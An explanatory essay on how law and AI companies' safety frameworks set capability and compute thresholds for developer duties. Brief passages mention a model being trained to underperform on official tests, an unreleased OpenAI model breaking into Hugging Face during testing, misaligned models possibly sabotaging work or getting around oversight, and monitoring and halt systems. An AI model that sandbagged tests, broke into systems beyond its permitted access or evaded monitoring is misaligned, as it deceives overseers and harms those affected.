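Others would keep people responsible however capable AI becomes. Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists in October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes heavier liability for the people and companies behind the most capable systems. According to Czyszczoń, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson also warns that treating machines as agents could shift blame from their designers to the supposed autonomy of an algorithm.

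Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. A 2022 Idaho law denies it to AI, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. Utah's House Bill 249 (2024) forbids government bodies from granting or recognising it. Neither law makes an exception for AGI or superintelligence, so reaching either level would not by itself make a machine a legal person in those states, though the legislatures could change the laws.

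The warning about human responsibility is more convincing than the claim that no machine could ever be responsible. Whether a machine could be a moral agent depends on unresolved questions about consciousness and moral understanding. But even if it could, its developer would not necessarily be less responsible. An employer can be liable for an employee's negligence even though the employee is a responsible adult, and a person who orders a crime is no less guilty because someone else willingly carries it out.

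Compensation is different because the shares must add up to the whole loss. The Florida jury divided fault between Tesla and the driver. If a jury could similarly assign 30% of the fault to an AI with no money, the victims would lose 30% of their compensation unless the law made someone else pay it.

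## Whether assigned responsibility should rise smoothly

Courts can divide compensation into shares of any size, and legislatures could increase AI developers' duties gradually as their systems improve. Legal scholars disagree about whether the law should work this way. They have mainly discussed crimes and accidents, but their arguments also apply to AI.

### The Continuity Argument

Segev (2021), in *Continuity in Morality and Law*, sets out the case for gradual rules, which Kolber has championed. The argument is that morality is usually continuous, or smooth in Kolber's sense, and the law should usually track morality, so the law should often be continuous. The conclusion is only "often" because both premises allow exceptions. If morality is continuous in 80% of cases, and the law should track it in 80% of those, the law should be continuous in 64% of all cases.

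For example, suppose two drivers cause identical accidents, but one was driving just carefully enough and the other fell slightly short. The first owes nothing and the second may owe millions, though the moral difference between them seems tiny. The same could happen to two AI developers if a reasonable company would have tested a model for 20 days, and one developer tested for 20 days but the other for 19.

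Segev's first doubt is that most moral theories make sharp distinctions. Standard consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, counts only the act with the best results as right. If the best amount for a well-off person to give away each month is $1,000, giving $990 is almost as good and giving nothing is very bad, but both are wrong under the theory. Theories that forbid certain kinds of act, such as intentional killing, also have sharp boundaries. If the line between right and wrong is this important, the two drivers differ greatly, and the law may treat them very differently too.

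In response, Segev favors scalar consequentialism, which ranks acts from best to worst and measures the distances between them without calling any of them obligatory or wrong. On this theory, giving $990 is nearly perfect. Segev therefore accepts the first premise, but admits that it depends on "a radical and unpopular view". Anyone who thinks a developer either did its duty or didn't has less reason to accept the premise.

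The second, more damaging doubt is that concern about undeserved suffering can support a blunt rule as well as an exact one. A driver doing 65 on an empty road with a limit of 60 may be doing nothing wrong, and so may not deserve a fine. An exact law against "unjustified risks" could spare that driver, but drivers and police would find it harder to apply than a speed limit, and it might prevent fewer crashes, whose victims may not deserve to suffer either. Which rule is better depends on what each would do in practice. Segev concludes that nobody has the evidence to say that law should usually be continuous, and thinks existing law is as likely to be too continuous as not continuous enough.

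Segev adds that the objection to an undeserved penalty grows with its severity, so a blunt rule is easier to defend when it leads to a small fine than when it leads to years in prison. The same should be true of duties for AI developers. A threshold for filing a report can be crude, because a developer who has to file one unnecessarily loses little, but a threshold for banning a release needs to be set much more accurately.

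### Lines drawn in the dark

Lawmakers can't place a threshold well unless they know what it is for. Kolber (2021), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, imagines 100 women standing in order of height and asks where "tall" begins. Some people would pick the tallest 10 and others the tallest 40. Nobody could say who was right without knowing whether "tall" meant tall enough to reach a certain shelf or to play professional basketball.

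American juries often have to draw lines with almost as little information. In many states a reckless killing is manslaughter, or murder if the recklessness was extreme. Jurors must decide where "extreme" begins, and courts normally don't tell them what sentence each verdict carries. If jurors knew that manslaughter carried up to ten years in prison and murder at least eleven, they could ask whether the defendant deserved more than ten.

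Like "tall", "AGI" has no fixed threshold, and where people draw the line can depend on what the label is used for. Suppose a legislature asks a panel of experts to certify when a system becomes an AGI, but doesn't tell them what certification will lead to. If the developer would only have to register the system, an expert might certify one that matched people at most office tasks. If the system would be banned from release, the same expert might first want evidence that it could cause serious harm.

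Kolber also warns against borrowing a line from a place where crossing it has different consequences. Parents who ground their children for a day can learn little from what other parents punish with a month's grounding. Even within one country, the meaning of a legal term can change. In 1976 the US Supreme Court upheld an arrest without a warrant, partly because an old common-law rule allowed such arrests for felonies. But the old law had treated even kidnapping as a lesser offence. As legislatures made more crimes felonies, they also widened the power to arrest without a warrant, whether or not they meant to. The scope of a statute that used "AGI" without defining it could likewise widen or narrow as usage changed.

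Kolber suggests giving decision-makers more information about consequences, but the more general remedy is to make the law smoother where possible. When a rule is smooth, a small error in setting it has only a small effect on the result.

### A step and a slope

Raising duties smoothly can limit the error when a legislature misjudges where they should begin. In a simple model, capability runs from 0 to 100 and the right level of duty rises evenly with it, so a system at 30 should have a duty of 30. If the legislature adopts a sloping rule but starts it 10 points too late, a system at 30 gets a duty of 20 and one at 80 gets 70, and no duty is wrong by more than 10.

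Another legislature intends to assign no duty below 50 and a duty of 100 from 50 up, but mistakenly sets the threshold at 60. The rule then assigns no duty to systems from 50 to just under 60, an error of 100, and the intended duty to all other systems.

This comparison supports Kolber less than it seems to. If systems are spread evenly across the scale, the misplaced step causes an error of 100 for a tenth of them, an average error of 10 across all systems. The misplaced slope has an average error of 9.5. The total error is about the same, but the step concentrates it on a few systems, while the slope spreads it over nearly all of them. Concentrating the error is worse if the first few safeguards prevent most of the harm, because the step leaves some systems with no safeguards.

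Whether duty rises gradually or in one step can matter more than the capability at which it starts to rise. The table shows how far four rules are, on average, from the right level of duty. In the last column, the right duty jumps from 0 to 100 at a capability of 50, perhaps because operators cannot stop systems above that level.

| Rule | Right duty rises evenly | Right duty jumps at 50 |
|---|---|---|
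| Slope, correctly placed | 0 | 25 |
| Slope, 10 points too late | 9.5 | 25.5 |
| Step at 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Step at 60 | 26 | 10 |

The case for raising assigned responsibility gradually, rather than in one step, depends on whether control, foresight and the other grounds of responsibility also change gradually. A misplaced slope is better than a perfectly placed step if the right duty rises evenly, but every slope in the table is worse than a misplaced step if the right duty jumps.

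### Cases that nobody can rank

A rule that raises responsibility smoothly also needs cases that can be ranked by degree. Katz and Sandroni (2021), in *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality*, argue that legal cases generally can't be ranked this way. Some killings are clearly self-defence and others clearly are not, but those in between have no order. If a court can't measure how close a killing came to self-defence, it can't reduce the killer's liability in proportion.

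Katz and Sandroni take an example from the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott. Whether a group is a crowd depends on how many people it contains and how close together they are. A thousand people scattered around Hyde Park might be a borderline crowd, and so might six people shouting in a tight group outside a government building. If a seventh person joins the smaller group, it becomes more of a crowd, but it still isn't clearly more of a crowd than the thousand in the park. If the two groups had been equal before, the seventh person would have put the smaller one ahead. So the two groups weren't equal, even though neither was more of a crowd than the other.

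A hiring committee with about six jobs to fill and 100 candidates can face the same difficulty. Its members all reject 90 candidates and all want to hire three, but they disagree about the other seven. Katz and Sandroni expect the committee to hire either three people or ten. It can defend hiring three because every member supports them, or ten because each has the support of at least one member. To hire exactly six, it would have to rank the seven disputed candidates, and reasonable methods of combining the members' views would produce different rankings.

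The voting paradox shows how such a ranking can fail. With three voters and three options, one majority can prefer a to b, another b to c, and a third c to a. Tests of AI systems can produce the same cycle, as in the table, which ranks three imaginary models.

| Test | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computers | A | B | C |
| Planning biology experiments | B | C | A |
| Working without supervision | C | A | B |

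Model A beats B on two of the three tests, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Whichever model a regulator called the most capable, another would beat it on most tests. Averaging the scores would avoid this circular ranking, but someone would first have to decide how much biology skill equals a given amount of hacking skill. Real systems are so uneven in their skills that this decision could determine how they rank.

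Fault can be just as hard to rank. Katz and Sandroni note that a court could grade negligence by the harm a person risked, or by how far that harm exceeded the benefit of taking the risk. Suppose one developer saves $1 million by omitting a safeguard that would have prevented an expected loss of $21 million. Another saves $90 million by omitting one that would have prevented an expected loss of $100 million. The second developer risked more harm, but the first developer's choice had the larger expected net loss, $20 million against $10 million. A penalty based on one measure would therefore sometimes fall as the other measure rose.

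### How much order a slope needs

Katz and Sandroni make a good case that complete rankings are often unavailable, but a gradual rule may need only a partial ranking. For example, seven people standing close together are more of a crowd than six. Similarly, if one AI system is at least as good as another at every dangerous task and better at some, its developer's duty should be at least as great. This principle can't put A, B and C in order, but it rules out any scheme in which a developer's duty shrinks as its system becomes more dangerous.

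Regulators could also make responsibility rise with each ability at its own rate, so nobody would have to decide which model was the most advanced. A's developer would then owe the most protection against computer break-ins, B's the most protection against biological misuse, and C's the most supervision.

Separate slopes would not work for a duty that covers the whole system, such as obtaining a licence before release. For those duties, the hiring committee's choice suggests two thresholds. The duty could begin when any one test shows danger, or only when all of them do. The first is more cautious, and both are easier to explain than a threshold of, say, four tests out of seven. But Katz and Sandroni concede that the committee's choice between three and ten would be "rather ad hoc", so their argument weakens the case for slopes without establishing where a step should go.

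Accident law is also a large exception to their claim that courts avoid in-between outcomes. In many places, accident victims who were even slightly at fault used to recover nothing. Kolber notes that most jurisdictions have replaced this rule in recent decades with some form of comparative negligence, which reduces the award in proportion to the victim's fault. A victim who was 20% to blame for a $100,000 loss now typically gets $80,000. Some jurisdictions combine this gradual reduction with a cutoff, allowing recovery only if the defendant was more than half responsible. There, a victim who was 49% to blame for the same loss gets $51,000, while one who was 51% to blame gets nothing. Juries can divide fault this way because they only have to compare the people involved in one accident, not rank every accident.

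### Why laws use lines

Kolber accepts that bumpy rules can have practical advantages. They can give people clearer notice of what the law requires, cost courts less to apply and leave officials less discretion. A developer can plan around a fixed threshold, but under a finely graded rule it might not know its obligations until a regulator had measured its system. The economist David Friedman gives a related reason in *mapping problems*. Fact-finders who can't say precisely how likely it is that a defendant was negligent may still be able to say whether it is more likely than not.

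AI measurements are often imprecise enough for Friedman's point to apply. If required testing had risen in proportion to Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, the top of the estimated range would have meant 12 times as much testing as the bottom. With a single threshold at four hours, the requirement would have been the same across the whole range, because all of it was on one side of the threshold.

Some duties can't rise smoothly because they are indivisible. *Discontinuities in Criminal Law* (Eisenberg, 2021) accepts gradual punishment as an ideal but sees serious obstacles to it. Courts can adjust a fine by a dollar or a sentence by a day, but being in prison is different in kind from being at home. Rhode Island lets some offenders swap each day in prison for two days of home confinement with electronic monitoring. This sets how much home confinement replaces a day in prison, but it doesn't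 create a punishment halfway between the two.

A legislature could easily increase some of an AI developer's duties in small steps, such as the amount of insurance, the hours of testing or the number of outside reviewers. Permission to publish a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, is much harder to grant in steps, because the developer can't take the weights back once they are public.

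The main practical argument against thresholds is that developers may stop just below them. Suppose a duty that costs $20 million begins at a capability of 50, and each extra point of capability is worth $1 million to a developer. A company that had planned to build a system at 55 would do better to stop at 49, since it would give up $6 million and save $20 million. Crossing the threshold would be profitable only if the company could get beyond 69. If the duty instead cost $400,000 for each point of capability, every extra point would still be profitable.

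Regulators might welcome this restraint if the extra capability was dangerous. But a developer could also avoid the duty without reducing the danger, by training its model to do badly on the official tests or by selling two systems that each scored 49 and worked well together. A duty that rose gradually with the score would reduce the reward for such tricks but not remove it, because a lower score would still save the developer some money.

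Several small steps may be a reasonable compromise. A legislature could divide the scale into five equal bands, with duties of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If the right duty rises evenly, no system's duty would be wrong by more than 10. If the legislature placed the boundaries 10 points too high, some systems' duties would be 20 lower than intended, compared with 100 lower under a single step. Developers would still know in advance where each duty began, and would gain less by staying just below a boundary.

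### Liability in proportion to the evidence

Courts can also handle doubt about the facts more gradually. In most civil trials, raising the probability that a claimant's account is true from 49% to 51% changes the award from nothing to the full loss. Under proportional liability, the court instead awards the loss multiplied by that probability.

*All-or-Nothing, or Something* (Pelled, 2021) gives the example of a doctor who negligently misses an early cancer. The patient dies, but would have had a 30% chance of survival with prompt treatment. Under the usual rule, the doctor pays nothing because the patient would probably have died anyway. Under proportional liability, the doctor pays 30% of the loss.

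This affects doctors' incentive to be careful. In 100 such cases, the negligence would cause about 30 deaths and the doctors would pay nothing. If prompt treatment would have saved 70% of the patients, the negligence would cause about 70 deaths and the doctors would pay for 100. Either way, proportional liability would make them pay for about as many deaths as their negligence caused.

On economic grounds, Pelled recommends proportional liability when neither side nor the court can know the disputed fact. Some harms involving AI would fit this description. If a developer carelessly releases a chatbot that helps a fraudster, nobody may be able to tell whether the fraud would have succeeded without it. If a court estimated a 30% chance that the fraud would have failed without the chatbot, it could hold the developer liable for 30% of the loss.

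The economic case is weaker when one side knows the truth. A driver knows how fast the car was going, but a court can only estimate it. In Pelled's example, the limit is 60 miles per hour and the court's estimate may be off by up to 10 in either direction. Under the usual rule, slowing from 60 to 59 cuts the driver's chance of being liable from 50% to 45%. The driver saves 14 in expected damages and loses time worth 10, so the driver slows down, even though this prevents only 8 worth of accidents.

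Proportional liability makes people less cautious in such cases, because a small change in behaviour generally has less effect on what they expect to pay. It therefore helps when uncertainty makes people too careful, but does harm when uncertainty makes them too careless. A developer is in a similar position to the driver if nobody else knows how thoroughly it tested a model.

When both sides know the truth but the court doesn't, Pelled prefers all-or-nothing awards because they give each side more reason to tell a believable story. This assumes that a true account is easier to prove than an invented one. Pelled also thinks that corrective justice, the idea that wrongdoers should repair the harm they cause, favours all-or-nothing awards in general. Proportional awards are right on average but wrong in each case, because a doctor who caused a patient's death pays too little and one who did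 not pays too much.

*Half the Guilt* (Fisher, 2021) explores a similar idea for crime, where weaker evidence would lead to a lighter sentence instead of an acquittal. In medieval courts, full proof of a serious crime required two witnesses, but one witness could amount to "half proof" and justify a milder penalty. Fisher argues that matching sentences to the strength of the evidence could deter crime better, since many offenders fear a likely punishment more than a severe one. Fisher presents the idea as an intellectual exercise rather than a policy proposal.

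Friedman points out that punishing people who are 50% likely to be guilty means punishing innocent people half the time. This objection is less serious for compensation, because someone has to bear the loss after an accident, and if the court awards nothing, that person may be an innocent victim.

Proportional liability makes payments vary smoothly with the strength of the evidence, but it doesn't settle how duties should rise with capability. A developer's duty could begin abruptly at a capability threshold, and the developer could still pay only 30% of a loss for breaching it. Courts could also set payments in steps. *Stepwise liability* proposes a rule between all-or-nothing and proportional awards, under which liability rises in stages as a case moves through the courts.

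### The paradox of the heap

AGI raises the same puzzle as a heap of sand. One grain is not a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn something that is not a heap into one. If it never does, a million grains are not a heap either. Similarly, a chess program is not an AGI, and no single improvement, such as answering one more question correctly, seems enough to turn a system that is not an AGI into one. Yet it would be absurd to conclude that no number of improvements could produce an AGI.

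Philosophers disagree about where this reasoning fails. Some think one particular grain does make the difference, although nobody can know which. Others think some piles are neither definitely heaps nor definitely not heaps. Others think "this is a heap" becomes truer with each grain. This last view fits a sloping rule best, but it doesn't show that duties should follow degrees of truth. Vagueness alone is not an argument for a slope either, since, as Segev notes, people who call a moral threshold vague still assume that there are important moral boundaries and add only that some acts fall on neither side.

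The paradox makes any exact boundary for AGI partly arbitrary, but lawmakers can still have good reasons to set one. A fixed voting age, for example, lets everyone know who can vote. Lawmakers can also have reasons to choose a particular point within the unclear range. If starting a duty too late would be much worse than starting it too early, they should set the boundary near the bottom of the range.

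If duties increase gradually, they still need a starting point, but where it falls matters less because the first duties are tiny. If the full duty begins at a single threshold, a developer just above it can truthfully say that its latest improvement hardly changed the system. If regulators accepted that as an excuse, they would have to accept it again after the next small improvement, and the duty would never begin.

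## Thresholds that now trigger duties for AI developers

AI companies base some of the duties they set themselves on whether a model has particular dangerous abilities, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Laws in the European Union, California and New York rely mainly on how much computation a developer used to train a model. Neither the companies nor these laws use the arrival of AGI or superintelligence as a main threshold.

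### How a company turns an ability into a duty

A frontier safety framework is a company's policy on what it will do as its most advanced models become more dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Most of the frameworks follow similar steps.

A company can set a capability threshold by choosing a harm and working out what a model would have to be able to do to make that harm much more likely. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.

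The company then tests its models for that ability. Testers must get the model's best performance, because someone who wants a weapon will try hard to do the same. If the model has reached the threshold, or might have, the company must add safeguards before it goes further. These might include stronger protection against theft and filters that block dangerous answers. Eight of the twelve companies also set conditions for halting development.

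Developers can't test continuously, so they need a margin between the level that triggers a warning and the level that is dangerous. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, used a sixfold margin in effective computation, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a dangerous ability appears at 60 units, for example, the warning level is 10. If the company tests after every fourfold rise, a model that passes at 9.9 units is tested again by 39.6, before it reaches 60. With tests after every eightfold rise, the next one could come at 79, after the model had become dangerous.

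This margin works only if ability rises fairly smoothly with computation, as Google DeepMind's safety plan assumes. A skill that appeared without warning would make it useless. Anthropic dropped the fixed sixfold figure in October 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature for a precise number. It also doubled the maximum interval between full rounds of testing, from three to six months of post-training improvements, because the shorter interval had left teams too little time to test thoroughly.

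### Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), then in force, committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The policy grouped these measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Opus 4 was the first model to need ASL-3, which involved tighter security around the model's weights and real-time filters that checked conversations for help with weapons.

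Anthropic's announcement explained that it could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 could give the kind of help the threshold described, though it had done so for every earlier model. Anthropic had not found that Opus 4 could give such help, but the duty began because its policy since October 2024 had required a positive case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, and it could no longer make that case.

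One of the tests shows how unclear the evidence was. In a trial that Anthropic reported in Claude Opus 4's system card, small groups wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, those using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those using Opus 4 scored 63%. Opus 4 raised scores about 2.5-fold and Sonnet 4 about 1.7-fold. But the averages for Opus 4 and the internet group each had a margin of 13 points. If both were off by that much in opposite directions, the true effect of Opus 4 could have been as small as 1.3-fold or as large as 6.3-fold.

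Anthropic released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on the same day, but kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 and applied the new safeguards only to Opus 4. The measured difference between the models was moderate, but Anthropic's ability to be confident about the danger changed abruptly. If the policy had required proof that a model was over the threshold, Opus 4 would probably have stayed at ASL-2 too.

Anthropic also changed the required safeguards on 14 May, eight days before the release, so that ASL-3 security no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger was large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk. That reasoning is plausible for this threat, but the change shows that a company can alter what a threshold requires as well as where it is set.

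The safeguards also did not cover everything. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for contractors' conversations for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A duty can begin on a single day even if the protection it is meant to provide is introduced unevenly.

Uncertainty about the threshold continued long after the release. In August 2026, according to a summary carried by the investor site Webull, Anthropic was acting as though its models had crossed the threshold for significantly helping people make such weapons. It did not think the models could yet replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop new weapons of this kind.

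### Three frameworks in late 2026

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, took effect in July 2026. The latest full version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, though the company announced a rewrite in August 2026 and has since added new procedures. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
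|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, one for automated research | High and Critical, for each type of danger | Critical Capability Levels, with lower Tracked Capability Levels in some areas |
| Effect of crossing | Anthropic carries out its own plan and recommends stricter measures for the whole industry | High requires safeguards before release, Critical requires them during development too | Safety and security measures, some of which begin before the critical level |
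| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | Mainly the company's own internal bodies |

Anthropic has loosened its framework most openly. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The February 2026 rewrite replaced that commitment with two lists, one of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, and one of what it thinks every leading developer should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow the second list if other developers don't.

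The two lists can change by very different amounts at the same threshold. When a model can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that developers protect it even against well-funded attackers, which would probably require security at roughly level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. At that threshold, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers. Responsibility therefore increases much more under the recommendations than under Anthropic's own commitments.

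Anthropic's reason is that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has clear evidence that it leads its competitors in building a model that passes its threshold for automated research. The delay would last until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The duty to delay could therefore end because a rival caught up, even if Anthropic's model had become no safer.

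*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays an objection from the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that the rewrite abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. The collective action argument is serious, but every developer could make it at once, and if each waits for the others, no capability threshold will make any of them stop.

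The other two companies have made similar allowances. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. In the same framework, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a main category of danger. In February 2025, Google DeepMind added to its framework that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In 2024 it had aimed to test models after every sixfold rise in effective computation, but in the 2025 version it promised only regular tests.

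Google DeepMind has since made its framework more gradual. It says it applies safety and security measures before a model reaches a critical level (Google DeepMind, 2025), and in April 2026 it added the lower, tracked levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers these levels an improvement but finds the new governance section thin and the framework still dependent on internal judgement, with little external accountability.

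Anthropic moved away from safety levels because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It gave this reason in March 2025, when it dropped its promise to define the tests for each level by the time it built a model at the level below. The reason also bears directly on the three-tier scheme of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. A model might be close to the threshold for weapons and far from the one for automated research. A company that waited for a model to reach a whole new level would add some safeguards too late and others too early.

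### OpenAI's move to stages

Safeguards that depend on a company's estimate of a model's ability can fail when that estimate is too low. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI's new monitoring system had not been running on the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

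OpenAI then made the monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on all models at least as capable as one called Sol. This requirement still depends on a capability threshold, but one much lower than Critical. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computation and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI also paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold.

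OpenAI's Astra reached the highest level soon afterwards. As with Opus 4, the developer acted while it was still unsure, pausing work when it thought the model might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that it did. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model that month with stronger safeguards.

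Later changes tied more duties to a model's stage of development. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, OpenAI argued that it should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power use similar documents, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet make its own as rigorous as those industries do.

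In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, staff use and public release. A model must pass a review before moving to the next stage. During research, it trains without live internet access, and a central system can stop its output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Staff use requires alignment tests and close monitoring, and public release requires further protection against misuse.

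Responsibility under this system still changes in steps, but a company knows when it is about to let its staff use a model. It is less sure whether a model has become able to attack a well-protected network. Reviews tied to stages therefore cover models whose ability the company has misjudged, which a capability threshold might miss. Stages are less useful for deciding how strict each review should be, so OpenAI still needs to measure capability.

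### A threshold nobody can locate

Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closest to marking the start of an intelligence explosion. A model crosses it if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress has doubled in speed or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because of automated research, and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

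Doubling the speed of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, effective computation normally grows ninefold in a year, threefold from more computation and threefold from better algorithms. Doubling that speed would require an 81-fold gain in one year, because the yearly gains multiply. On the same basis, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times for the recent speed-up at Anthropic would correspond to a yearly gain of between 17-fold and 729-fold, with the 81-fold threshold inside that range.

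METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this kind of risk was very low.

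Anthropic had revised the definition on 8 July, a week before the date METR's finding applies to. Under the revision, the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be dramatically slower without AI. The company reasoned that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway improvement, and that steady progress might continue as it is. This reasoning fits the growth models in which automated research only offsets the growing difficulty of problems. The revision also means AI could take over most of the research, with a large loss of human control, before the duties begin.

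Anthropic must submit its risk reports to outside review only when a model passes this threshold and the public version of the report leaves out information important for judging the risk. Anthropic decides whether a model has passed the threshold, so it largely decides whether review is required. As a check, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can ask for a review at any time and must approve the reviewers.

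METR's October review dealt with another danger, that misaligned models might sabotage important work. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from very low to low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the new rating as a best guess, but based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

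The review was relatively light, since METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. If limited ability is the main thing keeping risk low, each improvement in ability weakens METR's argument, even if safeguards stay the same. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

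### Three laws and their triggers

The legal thresholds are easier to locate, because they use quantities that a developer can count.

| Law | Trigger | What changes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations of training computation | The law presumes systemic risk and adds duties on testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | The developer notifies the European Commission, which can accept or reject a rebuttal and can designate other models |
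| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, plus annual revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties | Reports on new models and safety incidents, plus a published safety framework for large developers | The developer applies the test, and the state attorney general can sue |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same two figures, after a 2026 amendment | A published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours | The developer applies the test, with oversight from a new state office |

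The EU AI Act places lighter duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, such as keeping technical documents and publishing a summary of the training data. Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, but it must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The extra duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

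California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European one. At their recent growth rate, the largest training runs take about 20 months to grow from the European threshold to the Californian one. Any developer above the Californian threshold must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models.

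The revenue test can change a company's duties without any change in its AI. If a developer with a model above the threshold earns $490 million in 2026 and $510 million in 2027, its duty to have a framework begins on 1 January 2028, because the law uses revenue from the previous calendar year.

New York's law originally set its threshold partly by the cost of computation, and would have barred a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendment brought the text close to California's and removed that ban. The law now mainly requires developers to plan, disclose and report. A developer that crosses the threshold in either state therefore takes on new obligations but does not need anyone's permission to release its model.

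In California, thresholds for computation and revenue determine which companies must have a framework describing the capability thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk. Each company sets its own capability thresholds, but once it has published them, the state can penalise it up to $1 million for each failure to follow them.

This gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic handles SB 53 in a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Calvin objected that the separate document is weaker and contains nothing binding about internal use of models, while Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. OpenAI also has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the Californian and European rules. It applies to models the company has released and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around human oversight.

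### Just below the line

Legislators use training computation as a proxy for danger, so a model just below the threshold can be as dangerous as one just above it. Suppose one developer trains a model with 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and a year later another trains one with 9 × 10²⁴. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the second run is equivalent to about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations at the first developer's efficiency. The European presumption covers only the first model, even though the second is probably more capable.

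A fixed compute threshold becomes looser every year in one respect, because developers can get the same ability with less compute. It also becomes stricter in another, because as the largest training runs grow, it covers more and more models that are well behind the frontier.

The EU Act lets the Commission extend the duties to a model trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold, taking account of test results, autonomy and the number of users. The Commission first has to find out about the model, so a developer that attracts little attention may escape the duties for some time. SB 53 gives no official this power, so Californian legislators would have to change the definition to cover such a model.

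### Thinking longer

Training computation is a less reliable proxy for a model's ability when the model improves through computation used after initial training. The Californian definition counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer, and the European one counts work to improve a model before release. But neither counts the computation a model uses to work on a user's problem, even though more of it can make the model far more effective.

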